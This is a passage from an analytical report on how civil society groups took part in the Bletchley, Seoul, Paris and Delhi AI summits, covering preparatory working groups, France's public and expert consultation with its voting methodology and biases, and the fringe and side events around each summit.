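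| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Over 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies | Projects on cybersecurity and information manipulation |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier, with Abhishek Singh of India | 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 companies and 10 civil society organisations | Map of governance needs and a review of existing initiatives |

A steering committee gave the five groups general direction and met five times. Its members came from about 40 countries and international institutions, as well as from universities, companies and civil society. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) puts the number of countries and institutions at about 30. The press kit lists more than 700 people in the contact groups, while the ministry's page lists more than 800. These differences may only reflect different dates, but they make it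 hard to work out what share of the seats outsiders held.

Civil society was sometimes a small minority, but in the trust group it outnumbered companies by about five to three, the reverse of the balance at Seoul. The organisers also held five separate meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended, and five other institutions ran a consultation of citizens.

It is less clear how members were chosen. The press kit refers readers to the Élysée's website for the groups' membership but gives no selection criteria. The experts who signed Renaissance Numérique's call for open selection that February also complained that institutions typically listen to civil society only after making decisions. That complaint fits Britain better than France, where outsiders joined the groups before the outcomes were decided.

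The governance group left the fullest account of its work. After seven months of meetings, its two chairs, the officials Singh and Verdier, published their conclusions in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They reported that the group agreed on broad principles such as accountability and respect for human rights, but discussed how different countries' standards and policies could fit together without reaching a conclusion. They then argued that the world needs a designed system of AI governance, while admitting that the group had not properly debated the question. Members had supplied much of the material, but the chairs were free to add a conclusion of their own.

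The group had also compiled a review of AI governance initiatives around the world, based on what the organisations behind them reported. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it, because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those reports. They shared it with the group's members, the international organisations concerned and the diplomats working on the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Their reason was defensible, but the decision gave the ten civil society organisations in the group a document that those outside it could not read or challenge.

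The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists eight outside bodies among its signatories, although normally only governments and intergovernmental organisations sign the summit's declaration. They include the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group; BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations; the university Sciences Po; and the AI company Hugging Face. They may have sat on the steering committee, but the statement does not explain why they are included. Their signatures do not show that they negotiated anything, and if Komaitis is right that only governments contributed to the statement, the eight endorsed a text that others had written.

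The contact groups had more opportunity to shape separate initiatives. The summit launched a public interest AI platform and a network of observatories on work, both of which the relevant groups had been preparing. Governments, companies and foundations had their own reasons to support these projects, so their launch is only weak evidence of civil society's influence. Hickok and colleagues judge that the steering committee and working groups had "variable impact", which seems fair. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that she hoped Paris had set "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation.

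### India: seven working groups and the rooms next door

India asked for views before it had settled its themes. More than 600 people responded through MyGov, the government's website for public participation, and officials consulted over 500 organisations, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*. There were also brainstorming sessions in Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. On paper, this is the clearest case of outsiders helping to shape an agenda, but the number of responses doesn't measure their influence. Judging that would require knowing which themes the government had in mind beforehand and which it changed.

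The result was seven themes, which the government called "chakras", or wheels. The Hitavada's *‘India-AI Impact Summit’ to focus on 7 Chakras for real-world applications* lists them:

- human capital
- inclusion for social empowerment
- safe and trusted AI
- science
- resilience, innovation and efficiency
- democratising AI resources
- economic development and social good

Each theme had a working group with an Indian chair and co-chairs from other countries. Debjani Ghosh chaired the group on economic growth and social good, with the Netherlands and Indonesia as co-chairs, according to IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*. She works at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and once headed Nasscom, the technology industry's main association. Rajesh Aggarwal, the top civil servant in the state of Maharashtra, chaired the inclusion group. Balaraman Ravindran,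 an academic computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the safety group, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. The electronics and IT ministry had chosen him, according to the university's director.

In the podcast interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran said that only countries and international organisations had taken part in the safety group, and no companies. He was correcting the interviewer, who had mentioned the diversity of its stakeholders. By his account, rights groups and unions had no seats of their own either. Official descriptions make the membership of the working groups sound broader. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* refers to "governments, international organizations, and experts". Ravindran was talking about only one of the seven groups, and the others may have worked differently.

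Outsiders had to get their views to the groups in other ways. The simplest was a form on the economic growth group's web page with room for 2,000 characters. Some chairs held consultations, and the Indian non-profit IT for Change took part in three of them, on human capital, resilience and access to AI resources, according to its *AI development in India*.

The safety group met behind closed doors in Chennai on 11 December 2025 while a pre-summit event took place alongside it, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office. Outsiders could get close to the meeting by taking part in that event. Its provisional programme, CeRAI, IIT Madras' *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, included a panel with Jhalak Kakkar, one of Hickok's co-authors, and speakers from Microsoft and Anthropic. It also included two closed roundtables of about 20 people each, one on governance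 guidelines and the other on a shared collection of AI safety resources.

Those two subjects became the safety group's two products. Anyone at the roundtables therefore had a chance to comment on work intended for the summit, which was a better position than speaking on the panel. The programme did not list the roundtable invitees.

India also created five expert engagement groups, according to *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in Organiser, a weekly with links to the Hindu nationalist movement RSS. The Global Network Initiative and its partner centre in Delhi contributed to two of these groups. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* reports that the two organisations helped to shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. If so, they came close to drafting the commitments. But this is their own account, and they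 had spent almost a year building relations with the Indian government. A small organisation in Nairobi without a partner in Delhi would have struggled to do the same.

Accredited pre-events were much easier to arrange, and there were about 300 of them. Those listed on the economic growth group's page include a closed roundtable by the Tony Blair Institute in London, a coding workshop for military doctors in Pune and a panel on getting the best return from AI in finance. Several organisers promised a white paper for the summit. Accreditation gave an event official recognition and a place on the website, but did not require working groups to read these papers.

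### What India's groups produced

The safety group's first product was the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tests and good practice for countries with limited resources. Governments did not commit enough money for it to develop anything new, so it began as a repository for other people's work. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea when the group proposed it, according to Singh and Ravindran, so companies could evidently make their views heard without being members.

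The second was a guidance note, endorsed by 22 countries, on the issues a national AI policy should cover. Ravindran and his colleagues wrote a first draft that borrowed principles from India's AI guidelines, and the group revised it over several rounds. He thought almost none of those countries would have supported a more prescriptive text. He also said the note drew on a lot of input from the Global South, though he did not say which organisations supplied it or which passages it affected.

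Other groups proposed a collection of successful AI projects, a network of scientific institutes and a plan for spreading the use of AI. The government published the results on its IndiaAI website, and the third day of the summit opened with a session on them, according to NeGD's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey*. According to *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, the declaration followed the same seven themes and was organised around the groups' results. India's working groups thus had a visible way to get their results into the declaration's main text, which the French contact groups seem to have lacked.

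### How far outsiders got

| Preparatory body | Who chose the outsiders | Highest degree of participation that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| British events | Government and possibly its partners | Speaking |
| French steering committee | French organisers, on unclear criteria | Shaping the agenda |
| French contact groups | French organisers, on unclear criteria | Shaping the agenda; perhaps drafting some separate initiatives |
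| Indian working groups | Ministry (the academic chair); individual chairs (consultations) | Drafting for the chair; speaking for the others |
| Indian expert groups | Unclear | Perhaps drafting companies' voluntary commitments |

France gave civil society the best formal position, with seats beside governments for months. India gave one academic more control over a text than any campaigner is known to have had in Paris, but he was the government's appointee. In both countries, outsiders had the least access to the bodies closest to the declaration. In France, civil society groups helped prepare projects to accompany a statement that governments wrote. In India, the working groups that contributed to the declaration were made up of governments and international organisations, at least on safety.

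None of the three hosts appears to have published its reasons for accepting or rejecting the contributions it received. Britain's summary ends with steps the government had already taken, but it does not link them to particular contributions or explain why officials set others aside. Singh and Verdier reported the governance group's conclusions without identifying who had argued for what, and India published finished products. Hickok and colleagues describe the path from outside input to outcomes as undefined at all the summits. Comparing the base document for India's guidance note with the version that 22 countries endorsed would show what changed, but the consultation records would be needed to show who had asked for the changes.

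## France's public and expert consultation before the Paris summit

The French organisers picked the members of the steering committee and the contact groups themselves. Everyone else could take part in a public consultation in the autumn of 2024. Members of the public and civil society groups proposed ideas online and voted on each other's, and academics and organisations separately sent written contributions on the summit's themes.

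### Five organisers and a partnership with the presidency

Five institutions ran the consultation:

- Sciences Po, a university in Paris, through its centre for technology and global affairs
- the AI & Society Institute, based at the École normale supérieure, also in Paris
- The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance and led the expert part
- the French Digital Council, an advisory body on digital policy
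- Make.org, whose platform for mass consultations hosted the online part

The consultation's organisers worked "in partnership with the French Presidency", according to their joint announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024). The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the project. Axel Dauchez, Make.org's co-founder, called the consultation a democratic turning point. Jean Cattan of the French Digital Council described it more modestly as a call to go further.

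The consultation's organisers promised to publish a summary of the contributions and present it to the summit's organisers in December 2024. Their announcement included no promise that anyone at the summit would respond. In Renaissance Numérique's call in February 2025, experts criticised this gap and asked for a duty to respond.

### From a proposal to a "popular idea"

Participants answered a single question: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The question was based on the premise that AI can serve the public good, so anyone who wanted less AI, or none, had to dispute that premise before answering.

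Participants wrote short proposals, usually one sentence long. Moderators checked each proposal before anyone could vote on it, according to the consultation's participation page. Other participants then voted for it, against it or neutral, and could add labels such as "Realistic" or "Nonsense!". After voting closed, Make.org sorted the proposals by their votes and grouped similar ones into broader ideas.

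Make.org published the results in a report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), and on a results page with the same title. Both record 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes, but they differ on the start date and the number of proposals. The report dates the consultation from 16 September to 4 November 2024, while the results page and the launch announcement give 18 September as the start. The report lists 575 proposals submitted and 502 validated, while the results page lists 649. The larger figure may be a raw total that includes duplicates or spam, but Make.org does not explain it. The analysis uses the 502 validated proposals.

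Make.org's report sets out the thresholds for sorting the proposals. Those near the edge of the two main categories had to pass a stricter second test before they could count towards an idea.

| Category | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | More than 60% in favour | More than 63% in favour |
| Controversy | Fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against | Fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against |
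| Rejected | More than 60% against | None |
| Low-frequency | More than 40% neutral | None |

If 200 people voted on a hypothetical proposal that employers should tell job applicants when software screens their CVs, with 130 in favour, 40 neutral and 30 against, it would have 65% support. It would pass both tests and could help to form a popular idea. If six of the supporters voted neutral instead, its support would fall to 62%. It would still be in the consensus category, but Make.org would not use it to form a popular idea. With 100 in favour, 40 neutral and 60 against, it would be controversial and would also pass the stricter test for that category.

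The categories do not cover every case, and some overlap. A proposal with 58% in favour, 32% neutral and 10% against fits none of them. One with 65% against meets both the first test for controversy and the test for rejection, so presumably rejection takes priority.

Make.org's results page also lists proposals with very different levels of support as "controversial". One participant proposed retraining workers for the age of AI, and 53% agreed while 29% disagreed. Another wanted hospitals to adopt AI management tools quickly to save money, and 28% agreed while 59% disagreed, one percentage point short of the level at which a proposal counts as rejected.

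### Fifteen popular ideas and nine controversial ones

The grouping produced 24 ideas under six themes. The numbers in brackets show how many proposals each idea contains.

| Theme | Popular ideas | Controversial ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Train people in the ethical use of AI and its biases (17) | Put AI into school curricula as a subject and a tool (21); widen access to AI (10) |
| Governance and democracy | Monitor AI's expansion and define its role (34); harmonise ethics and global governance (20); safeguard democracies (13); strengthen the law (12) | Use AI to guide public policy and democratic processes (19) |
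| Impact on society | Limit AI to specific uses and sectors (27); prevent and manage its effects on work (8); protect intellectual property and the arts (6) | Make job transition programmes general (14); stop the use of AI (14) |
| Transparency and trust | Identify AI-generated content (11); secure personal data (8); fund research on bias (7) | None |
| Public interest | Develop AI for health diagnostics (6); gradually use AI to improve public services (5) | Make administrative procedures easier (56); tackle public interest problems with AI (17); streamline public administration (14); simplify access to justice (6) |
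| Environment | Limit AI's environmental impact (10); use AI to anticipate natural crises (5) | None |

Most of the popular ideas concern control, protection or training. Only three (health diagnostics, public services and natural crises) are mainly about using AI more. Eight of the nine controversial ideas would have people use AI or adapt to it, and the ninth is a ban. Participants therefore agreed much more on controlling AI than on where to use it.

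Human control of AI had the strongest support. The idea of monitoring AI and defining its role drew 34 proposals and 86% agreement. It includes keeping AI under human control, preventing it from interfering in human decisions and preserving human contact in teaching and social life. The report's phrase "control AI before it controls us" sums up the mood. A related idea, with 27 proposals, was to restrict AI in fields such as recruitment, education and weapons, and to let the public debate where its development should speed up or slow down. Participants were more willing to accept AI in medical research.

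Global governance came close behind, at 85%. Participants proposed a world or European ethics committee, technical standards and an oath for people who use AI. They also wanted regular reports on AI modelled on those of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, and a commitment binding governments, civil society, academics and the large AI companies. Some of this work had already begun, as Yoshua Bengio's team had published its interim scientific report in May.

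Views on proposals about jobs depended on how they described the future. Participants supported anticipating job losses, preventing mass unemployment and protecting people whose work changes. They were divided about requiring companies to retrain their staff, and about proposals that treated the loss of some jobs as inevitable and AI as a positive solution.

The most surprising proposals were the 14 to stop using AI altogether. The results page gives the votes on two of them. One said that people should stop using AI because of its perverse uses, and 49% agreed while 39% disagreed. The other called for an outright ban on a technology that "destroys jobs and creates misery", and 44% agreed while 38% disagreed. The label "controversial" understates the support for these two proposals, since both had more supporters than opponents. This does not mean that the French public wanted to ban AI,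 for reasons given below.

Voters were cooler towards AI in public services than the organisers later suggested. *IA : la voie citoyenne*, the record by the Conseil national du numérique (French Digital Council) of a February 2025 meeting in Paris, reports Dauchez as saying that people were fairly favourable to such uses as long as AI supported decisions and did not make them. That condition matches the votes well, but the claim that people were favourable rests on one popular idea, with five proposals, which asks for gradual change and a continuing role for humans. The four controversial ideas in the same theme contain 93 proposals. Voters split 43% to 43% on a proposal to simplify all administrative procedures with AI, and rejected one to help judges sentence repeat offenders by 55% to 33%.

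### How grouping shapes the results

The choice of which proposals to group as the same idea affects what the public appears to want. The report describes the grouping as qualitative analysis, while the results page attributes it to an algorithm that uses the votes and the extra labels. An algorithm probably ranked the proposals while people named and described the groups.

AI courses in schools, for example, appear in both a popular idea and a controversial one. The popular idea, about ethical training, includes compulsory introductory AI courses in schools and universities. The controversial idea, about curricula, also includes AI courses in schools, so a minister could cite the consultation for or against them. The difference is probably that the popular proposals stressed risks and bias, while the controversial ones included using AI to replace some of what teachers do, but the headings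 alone don't show this.

The method also partly explains the high percentages. Only proposals with more than 63% support could count towards a popular idea, so an idea's average had to be above 63%. The 86% figure for monitoring AI therefore excludes any proposals on the subject that had 63% support or less.

The number of proposals is no better a measure of support. Easier administrative procedures drew 56 proposals, far more than any other idea, but divided voters. The 24 ideas contain 360 proposals in total, so if none appears twice, about 140 of the 502 validated proposals belong to none of them.

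Each theme in the report also has a page of commentary that did not come from the participants. The page on transparency, for example, warns that making algorithms accessible could harm companies' competitiveness, a concern that none of the popular ideas in that theme mentions.

### Who the voters were

Participants were volunteers who had heard about the consultation and cared enough to respond, not a sample drawn from the population. They could take part only in English or French. Make.org designs its platform to stop organised groups from distorting a vote, but volunteers can be unrepresentative even if they aren't organised.

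The online part of the consultation appears to have been mainly French, although the launch announcement had invited people "around the world". The published breakdowns cover age, gender and status but not country. However, Make.org compared the participants only with the French population, and most of the proposals it displays carry French first names.

| Age | Share of votes | Share of French population |
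|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 11% | 13% |
| 25–34 | 10% | 14% |
| 35–44 | 8% | 15% |
| 45–54 | 16% | 16% |
| 55–64 | 24% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 29% | 26% |

People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. Men cast 50% of the votes, women 46% and non-binary people 4%. These are shares of votes, not participants, so one person who voted on 100 proposals counts as much as ten people who voted on ten each. Private citizens appear to have written about 90% of the proposals, and academics and civil society groups the rest.

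Education is a more likely source of bias than gender, but the results do not cover it. In an earlier Make.org consultation about science, 74% of participants had at least three years of higher education. Dauchez called this a "classic bias" of such exercises in *A national survey of French people's interest in science*, an article by CNRS, France's national research organisation. That consultation was representative by age, gender and region, so a good match on those measures does little to rule out educational bias. CIANum, the council that replaced the French Digital Council, held its own open consultation a year later, which drew 6,122 respondents. It also warned of "community bias" in the results in *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026).

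The individual percentages would be imprecise even if the participants were a perfect cross-section of the public. On average, each validated proposal received about 242 votes and each participant cast about ten, so a typical voter judged only 2% of the proposals. In a random sample of 242 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the difference between 60% and 63% is well within the margin. The ten-point lead for stopping AI is also within the margin of error, because the margin on a gap between two answers is roughly twice as wide.

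The platform may have added to the distortion by letting visitors choose to vote on the proposals that were already the most popular, which gave early favourites more attention. The uneven timing of the votes may also have contributed. With 24 days remaining, the participation page showed 21,278 votes, so more than four-fifths of the final total came later. A burst of publicity is the most likely explanation, and if one newsletter or advertising campaign brought in most of the late voters, its audience largely decided the outcome.

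One of the controversial proposals, about training people to use AI at work, came from a participant called "Axa", which is also the name of a sponsor. If the participant was the company, its sponsorship did not win the proposal broad support, as 45% agreed and 38% disagreed.

For these reasons, the consultation cannot show what share of the public holds a view. It is more useful as a list of concerns, some of which a pollster might not have thought to ask about. A pattern across many proposals, such as the preference for human control, is also more reliable than any single percentage.

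### The experts' part

The Future Society collected the views of more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, trade unions and scientific organisations on five continents. This let unions contribute, after the British government had excluded them from the Bletchley summit. Accounts differ on whether the 200 were people or organisations, and they may have included both. The expert consultation was more international and more detailed than the public vote, with questions about how governments might carry out a proposal and who would coordinate it.

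The Future Society sorted the results into five priority areas:

| Priority area | Examples of what the experts proposed |
|---|---|
| Global governance | International scientific cooperation on AI risks; ways for civil society and the Global South to take part |
| Shared safety standards | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight |
| Education and work | A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking; an international task force on disruption to jobs |
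| Environment | A public ranking of AI systems by energy use; compulsory efficiency standards |
| Public interest | AI for healthcare, climate action and combating disinformation |

Within these areas, the experts' report proposed 15 deliverables that the summit could launch or agree on. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* describes four of them. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops ways to examine AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets.

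The first was a set of international standards for auditing AI. Auditors would assess a system's risks before release, monitor it in use, attack it to find weaknesses and review its effects afterwards. The second was the report card, which would track whether companies had kept their promises from earlier summits. No such check existed in late 2024, even for the Seoul commitments. The third was a shared testing framework, with a body to coordinate joint tests, for the network of government AI safety institutes, which had met in San Francisco in November. The last was an "AI Commons" that would involve citizens, especially those from marginalised communities, in designing AI.

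These four deliverables are much easier to act on than a call to monitor AI's expansion. A government can fund a report card or refuse to, and outsiders can see which it did. But OpenMined writes that its own submission inspired all four. If so, one contributor among 200 had an unusually large effect, in a field where it has technology to offer. Others may well have suggested the same things, but only the individual submissions would show how many experts supported each deliverable.

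The organisers were struck by how much the two parts agreed. According to the Conseil national du numérique, Constance Bommelaer de Leusse of the École normale supérieure said at the February meeting that experts and citizens shared most of their hopes and solutions, which showed that citizens had good instincts. Citizens asked for reports like the IPCC's, experts asked for scientific cooperation on risk, and both wanted AI education, independent scrutiny and less environmental damage. However, agreement is easier on broad themes, and the same institutions designed and summarised both parts. The experts' five areas also omit the ban, and their priorities don't reflect the public's doubts about AI in schools and government offices.

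### Delivery in December and presentation in February

The organisers delivered the results to the summit's envoys and working groups in December 2024, about two months before the summit. The results could still influence a project in preparation, but the contact groups had been meeting since the summer, and it was late to change what they were working on. Participants reached "speaking" on the five-degree scale. They may have helped to shape the agenda, but they had no right to a reply and saw no draft. The Future Society later scored how far the summit had carried out the consultation's priorities.

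The organisers presented the findings in public twice during the week of the summit. The first presentation was at the 7 February meeting at France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official assembly that represents organised civil society. Clara Chappaz, a junior minister, gave one of the opening speeches. The second was at an official side event on 11 February, the summit's second day. Renaissance Numérique, which co-organised the event, described the message to governments and companies as "constructive vigilance", a phrase that fits the popular ideas but hardly the proposals for a ban.

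Participants at that event suggested what governments should do next, and the organisers reduced the suggestions to ten priorities. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) reports how 44 civil society organisations then ranked them. An organisation's first choice earned ten points, its second nine, and so on, and each priority's score was the average of its points. The paper acknowledges that the sample is small and cannot represent civil society as a whole.

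Legally binding "red lines" against certain dangerous systems came first, with 7.25 points, followed by compulsory independent audits with 6.52. A strong role for civil society came fifth, with 4.73, and regular high-level AI summits came last. The Future Society's summary of the consultation had mentioned thresholds for oversight, a softer demand than a legal prohibition. The groups may have hardened their position after seeing the Paris summit's results, or the ranking exercise may have revealed a preference that the open-ended contributions had not made clear.

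## Fringe and side events from London to Delhi

The Paris meeting where civil society groups drew up those ten priorities was a side event, a meeting that someone other than the host organises around a summit, with or without the host's recognition. Side events are the easiest way for outsiders to take part, since an organiser needs only a room, some speakers and an audience. London had a week of them in 2023. By 2026 there were hundreds of sessions in and around the Delhi summit, and critics were asking whether these made up for outsiders' exclusion from closed meetings.

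### What side events do, and who pays

A summit gives people who work on AI in different countries a reason to be in the same city, and funders a reason to pay for their travel. Side event organisers choose their own subjects, so they can cover what the summit's host left out or write a rival agenda. Groups that meet there may agree on a joint position. Some officials who have come for the summit will agree to speak at side events, and journalists who can't get into the closed sessions need people to interview.

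Speaking at a side event does not even count as being admitted on the five-degree scale, because the event is outside the official meetings. A side event's influence depends on who is in the audience and whether they can still change anything. A workshop six months before a summit may reach an official working on one of its themes. A panel on the day the leaders meet can hardly affect that summit's declaration, though it may affect the next one.

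Companies, foundations or universities usually fund fringe events, and governments occasionally do. The summit host can recognise an event with anything from an official logo to a minister's speech. Organisers can do without funding or recognition, but they then have to find a cheap venue and persuade people to come.

### London: the AI Fringe

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit. Most of it took place at the British Library, with other events in Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol and Edinburgh. *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) describes it as completely independent of the summit and meant to complement it. The organisers wanted to bring industry, civil society and academia together and to give a platform to communities historically neglected in such debates. The programme moved from "AI for everyone" on the Monday to work, safety, law and democracy on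 the Thursday. The public could attend, and the organisers put recordings online.

The Fringe was separate from the government but on good terms with both ministers and the industry. Its report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, lists 24 partners, none of them a trade union. They include Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays, the law firm Clifford Chance and the software company Workday, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute. Four of the 24, including the British Academy and techUK, had also been partners in the government's programme before the summit.

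Faculty, a British AI company that worked with OpenAI, was a founding partner of the Fringe. In Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023), the company's co-founder Angie Ma said that the government was right to focus on the risks of the most recent advances. She also said that a government summit could fit only so many people in the room, and that the Fringe would make space for the rest. Her position was much milder than that of the campaigners who thought the summit had the wrong subject.

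Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke at the Fringe on the Monday morning, the same day the unions and rights groups published their open letter. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she thanked the consultancy Milltown Partners for putting on the events and called them "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of broader society heard. Her department's minister in the Lords had defended the decision not to invite the TUC four days earlier, and the Fringe allowed her to welcome a wide debate without changing the summit's guest list.

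Gina Neff, who ran a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, recorded the week in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023). On the Monday evening she went to a dinner hosted by the City of London and Donelan's department. On the Tuesday she gave interviews to Swedish and Canadian television and ended the day at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where Donelan and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, spoke. Neff also talked to Alondra Nelson and the social scientist Genevieve Bell, who were both about to go to Bletchley.

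An outsider at that reception could have talked to a minister and to two people who would be in the official meetings, but this was easiest for people who were already well connected. On the first day Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, described her journey to get into Britain. According to Neff, she asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. The British Library had opened its doors, but those lawyers could only watch the recordings.

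The programme covered subjects that the government had kept off its own agenda or given little time. The Thursday sessions listed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) began with AI and the future of work, the topic the government had given as its reason for leaving the unions out. DRCF (2023), the body through which Britain's digital regulators cooperate, announced a panel for the same day with senior staff from the competition, communications, financial and data protection authorities. These officials would have to apply the law to AI whatever the leaders agreed at Bletchley, so they may have been a more useful audience than a foreign minister for a group concerned with present harms.

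Companies also paid for events where their critics could speak. *Responsible AI as part of the AI Fringe* (2023), by the London venture capital firm Phoenix Court, describes a panel the firm hosted with another investor, Radical Ventures. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute led the panel, which covered subjects including regulation and human rights.

The Fringe's report came out early in 2024, as the government was responding to a consultation on its AI white paper. The foreword notes with approval that the response reflected some issues raised at the Fringe, including bias, privacy and skills. This is weak evidence of influence, because people had also raised them in the consultation.

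The report also shows that the participants were far from a common position. It has separate sections for academia, civil society, industry and a panel of members of the public who had followed the Fringe, each summarising only what that group agreed on. The civil society section calls for an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions. It argues that voluntary codes of the kind discussed at Bletchley do not make companies put safety first. The report states that it does not represent the views of the event's partners, which included Google DeepMind and Accenture.

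### A rival agenda in 45 minutes

Promising Trouble, a social enterprise led by Rachel Coldicutt, organised the AI and Society Forum, held on 31 October, as a response to exclusion. *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023) explains that people in civil society had worked all summer to widen the summit's scope and make it more transparent. By early October, Coldicutt thought this had failed. She offered 154 free tickets to campaigners, activists and people with direct experience of AI's effects, particularly those without a big institution behind them. Apart from a couple of keynotes, attendees would shape the programme.

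About 150 people came, roughly as many as at Bletchley. *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (Coldicutt, 2023) reports 40 contributors and 18 sessions. The sessions covered racial bias, automation in schools, AI at borders and in the courts, the money behind the technology industry, and the prospects for organising workers. Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, came for a separate conversation in the afternoon, so the more critical of the two London events also had contact with a government, though not the summit's host.

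Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, describes a 45-minute session run by Connected by Data in which participants tried to write a different agenda for Bletchley. The organisers started with 12 challenges that a House of Commons committee had identified, ranging from bias and privacy to existential risk, and added a few of their own. Participants thought the list focused too much on things and too little on people, so they added more. The five themes they voted to develop were all additions to the committee's list.

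| Theme | What the group wanted from its summit |
|---|---|
| People power | Citizens' juries, access to leaders, and companies that answer to more than their shareholders |
| Equity | Open foundation models, guaranteed data rights, and computing power as a basic utility |
| Democracy | A treaty on regulatory standards, and a "NATO for AI" without the military part |
| Regulatory capture | A government framework on AI and human rights, and regulation that puts people and the planet before profit |
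| Economic growth | Stable growth that benefits everyone and gives people more free time |

The vote is striking because the committee's list already included several present harms as well as existential risk, yet participants wanted to discuss who holds power over AI more than any particular danger from it. But a self-selected group in one workshop cannot speak for civil society, and most of the proposals were too broad for a negotiator to use. The treaty and the human rights framework were specific enough, but the summit opened the next morning and its programme had been settled long before.

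When the organisers asked for a five-word lesson for Bletchley, one person offered "Safety is the bare minimum". Another wrote "Please make this work well", which suggests that some of those present still had hopes for the official summit.

The forum and the Fringe were less separate than their tone suggests. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) listed the forum alongside the Fringe's events for the week, and Promising Trouble later contributed to the civil society section of the Fringe's report. Connected by Data, a small organisation, seems to have protested against the summit and worked with the industry's partners in the same week. It helped to coordinate the open letter to Sunak, ran the workshop at the forum and sat on the editorial team of the Fringe's report.

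The digest also mentions a "People's AI Summit" by The Citizens, a campaign group that tried to reach the delegates directly. The Citizens' *Ad Buy Statement* (2023) describes online adverts that ran from early Thursday, the summit's second day, on websites that people in and near the building were likely to visit. The group wanted delegates to know that they were targets of digitally altered images meant to distort opinion. It could run the adverts without being invited to the summit, but it could not be sure that any delegate would look at them.

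Also on the Thursday, Queen Mary University of London (2023) held an event with the Alan Turing Institute and a cross-party group of members of Parliament on ethical issues missing from the summit's agenda. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online, called the neglect of children's needs "a glaring omission".

### Seoul and Paris

In Seoul, South Korea itself ran a wider event, the AI Global Forum, alongside the summit's closed sessions so that more people could hear and discuss the official themes. Ministers are already present at a host-run forum and nobody has to raise money for it, advantages the London organisers lacked. But the host also chooses the speakers and subjects, so the six Korean groups that had complained about missing invitations would have gained little from the larger audience.

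The AI Fringe returned for the Seoul summit, but on a much smaller scale and in London. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024) describes a half-day event at the British Library in early June, about two weeks after the summit, with experts from Britain, South Korea and France. Neff complained there that the Bletchley summit had neglected civil society and the Global South, and her centre hoped that France would do better. It made sense to focus on France because the Seoul summit was over and the French preparatory groups were about to start work.

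Paris had about 100 events over about ten days. They included scientific conferences, a trade union counter-summit, and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, which covered how to involve people affected by AI in designing and governing it. The symposium was useful to people working in that field whether or not officials attended.

The civil society event on 11 February had official recognition, but it fell on the closed leaders' day, so its ten priorities could only influence later meetings. Ranking them at least gave the groups something to work on together.

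### Delhi: official events by application

India was the first host to let any organisation apply for official recognition of its event. The Government of India invited proposals from governments, companies, universities, charities and professional associations anywhere in the world, for events between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026. Those selected could use the summit's official branding, and the government told applicants that they could help to shape the summit's deliberations and outcomes. It did not accept events held entirely online, which would have been the cheapest for a small group abroad.

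The open call attracted well-funded organisers. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes 22 events by its publisher, the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The foundation's partners included India's foreign ministry and the Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of one of the country's largest companies. Factly's *AI in the Public Interest* advertised an official event on making public data easier to use. Factly, a civic technology organisation from Hyderabad, ran the event with support from Meta. Neither arrangement is improper, but an organiser whose event depends on a ministry or a technology company has a reason to avoid criticising either.

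Some of the smaller meetings during the summit week were more substantial than the larger ones. On 18 February, IT for Change and the Australian government co-organised a closed 90-minute discussion of public control over data and AI systems for officials from several governments, campaigners and academics. A public panel would have drawn a bigger audience, but the discussion would probably have been less frank.

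### The analysis of 793 events

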